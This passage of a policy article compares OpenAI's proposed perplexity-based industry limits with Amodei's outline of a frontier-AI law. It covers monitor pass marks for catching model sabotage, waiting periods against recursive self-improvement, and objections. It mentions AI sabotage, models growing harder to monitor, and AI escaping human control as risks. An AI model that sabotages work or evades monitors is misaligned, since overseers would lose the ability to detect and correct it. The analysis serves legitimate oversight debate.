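A pass mark therefore has to cover both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, for instance at least 95% of sabotage caught with no more than one false alarm in 100,000 actions. No agreed pass mark exists. Reuters found that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman didn't provide these details on 30 November.

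The trigger and the test also apply at different times. A model may reach the perplexity limit during pretraining, when it doesn't yet write out reasoning as a finished model does. The developer would have to test an earlier model, or quickly post-train a copy of the new one. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, so an earlier model would probably give too favourable a result. If the monitor caught 95% of one model's sabotage and 88% of its successor's, the next model could easily fall below a pass mark of 85%. The companies would need a safety buffer for monitorability as well as capability.

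### Amodei's outline of a law

Amodei called his proposal an early outline with five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it would cover only frontier companies. The first element is a risk assessment before training, internal use and release. It would examine the model's alignment and security, and how well staff can monitor it. Companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but could share the most sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

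Under the second element, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. They would also try to steal the models' weights and the company's algorithmic secrets. The third element would put evaluators inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei bases this on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

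The fourth element is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor. The fifth would let regulators block training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a limit on computation. He does not propose specific values for them, which a qualified agency would set.

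| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Shared industry standards | A law for frontier companies |
| What triggers the duty | Capability thresholds measured by perplexity and other evaluations | The start of training or internal use; capability thresholds set by an agency |
| What the company must show | Adequate safeguards, starting with monitorability | Acceptable risk, and safety that keeps pace with capability |
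| Who can stop the work | Not specified | Regulators, through a defined administrative process |
| Numbers proposed | None | 60 to 90 days for the waiting period; none for capability |

Amodei's law would change who writes the tiers. California lets a company raise a limit that has become inconvenient, but the fifth element of his proposal would forbid this. The law would also be stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which leaves most delays optional. A stricter law is consistent with Anthropic's argument that a company achieves little by stopping on its own, because the law would stop its American rivals too.

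### The waiting period

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which models improve their successors. Amodei would still allow AI to assist human researchers, but he wants to prevent a model from building its successor with no human involvement. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). During the wait, people could study the new model before it influenced the next one, and companies could use it for safety research. An agency could extend the period.

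For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Reuters noted 14 days is far shorter than the period he wants in law.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how short the offered slowdown was. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's position to an offer to slow to 50. He now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure and that the driver needed to stop. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, which he considered optimistic.

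Suppose the first of his six generations takes 180 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

| Wait after each model | Time for all six generations | Time for the last three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 354 days | 39 days |
| 14 days | 438 days | 81 days |
| 60 days | 714 days | 219 days |
| 90 days | 894 days | 309 days |

The wait makes little difference at first but a great deal later, because it limits how many generations a company can complete in a year, however fast its models work. With a wait of w days, the limit is 365 / w, which is 26 generations with Anthropic's two-week trial, but only six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day one. Häggström is right that two weeks would hardly slow a runaway process, but the trial can still reveal practical problems, such as staff struggling to tell capability research from safety research when both involve fixing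 errors in the training code.

The figures in the table are also upper limits. The older model can continue its research during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop. A company could take bigger steps between models, or divide a large improvement into several small ones that each fall short of "much more capable". Five successive gains of 10% compound to 61%. To prevent such splitting, a law would have to require comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

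### Objections and replies

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thought OpenAI's text amounted to saying "there are no limits" (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). The proposal includes no numerical limit and no enforcer. When Altman announced it, he called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. A numerical limit would be fairly easy to add. OpenAI expects unfamiliar abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so a first limit just above 0.70 would follow from its own reasoning. An enforcer is harder to find, and without one the standard would depend on companies halting expensive runs because of a score they calculated themselves.

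Amodei's law has an enforcer, but thezvi doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. A company could answer every question it is asked and still avoid the important issues. He points out that Anthropic already writes one document for California and a separate policy for itself. Auditors and embedded evaluators are the natural remedy, because they could compare the report with what the staff actually do. thezvi supports them but reports that evaluators now inside the companies have less than full employee access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A law could settle this by giving evaluators a right to the evidence and penalising them for leaking it.

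Another objection is that one country can slow only its own companies. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed progress by 90 days, three of them would use up a nine-month lead. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two for safety work, which is longer than that lead. His plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or a way to slow Chinese developers. He proposes tighter controls on chip exports and on remote access to data centres. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, which would leave more time but only postpone the problem.

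Some people in the industry worry more about regulators than about AI models. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep new competitors out. Hot Air, an opinion site, says the outside auditors would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

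Amodei's exemption for smaller companies answers part of this, although a new company would face the full cost once it reached the frontier. The waiting period might even help challengers if a law copied Anthropic's trial and applied only to models that advance the frontier, since a company catching up to the leader would not have to wait. The worry about auditors is easier to address, because a law could exclude anyone with ties to the companies they inspect or give the testing to government staff. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. A power to block training is useful only if officials can act quickly on uncertain evidence, but they could also use it to favour one company or to demand something unrelated to safety. The administrative process in Amodei's outline would let companies contest a decision, but the rule would be weaker if training could continue during an appeal.

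### Responses from other companies and Congress

Microsoft has given the strongest support to OpenAI's measure. Suleyman promised that Microsoft would report its pretraining progress on a shared test set, though a company can publish its score without agreeing to stop at a particular score. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural basis for limits and hoped that other companies would publish their scores.

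Anthropic had not released its scores when thezvi wrote about OpenAI's essay in November. The company had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December. He suggested that it had not released the scores because any new figure published during that period could expose it to lawsuits. He also noted that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named one that developers could share.

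Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A shared limit that excluded Google would recreate the problem both proposals are meant to solve.

Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei the same evening by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose one. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes developers can build them safely. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and asked every frontier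 developer to make the same commitment. Both a ban and a shared limit would require someone to decide, during a model's training, whether people will be able to control it.
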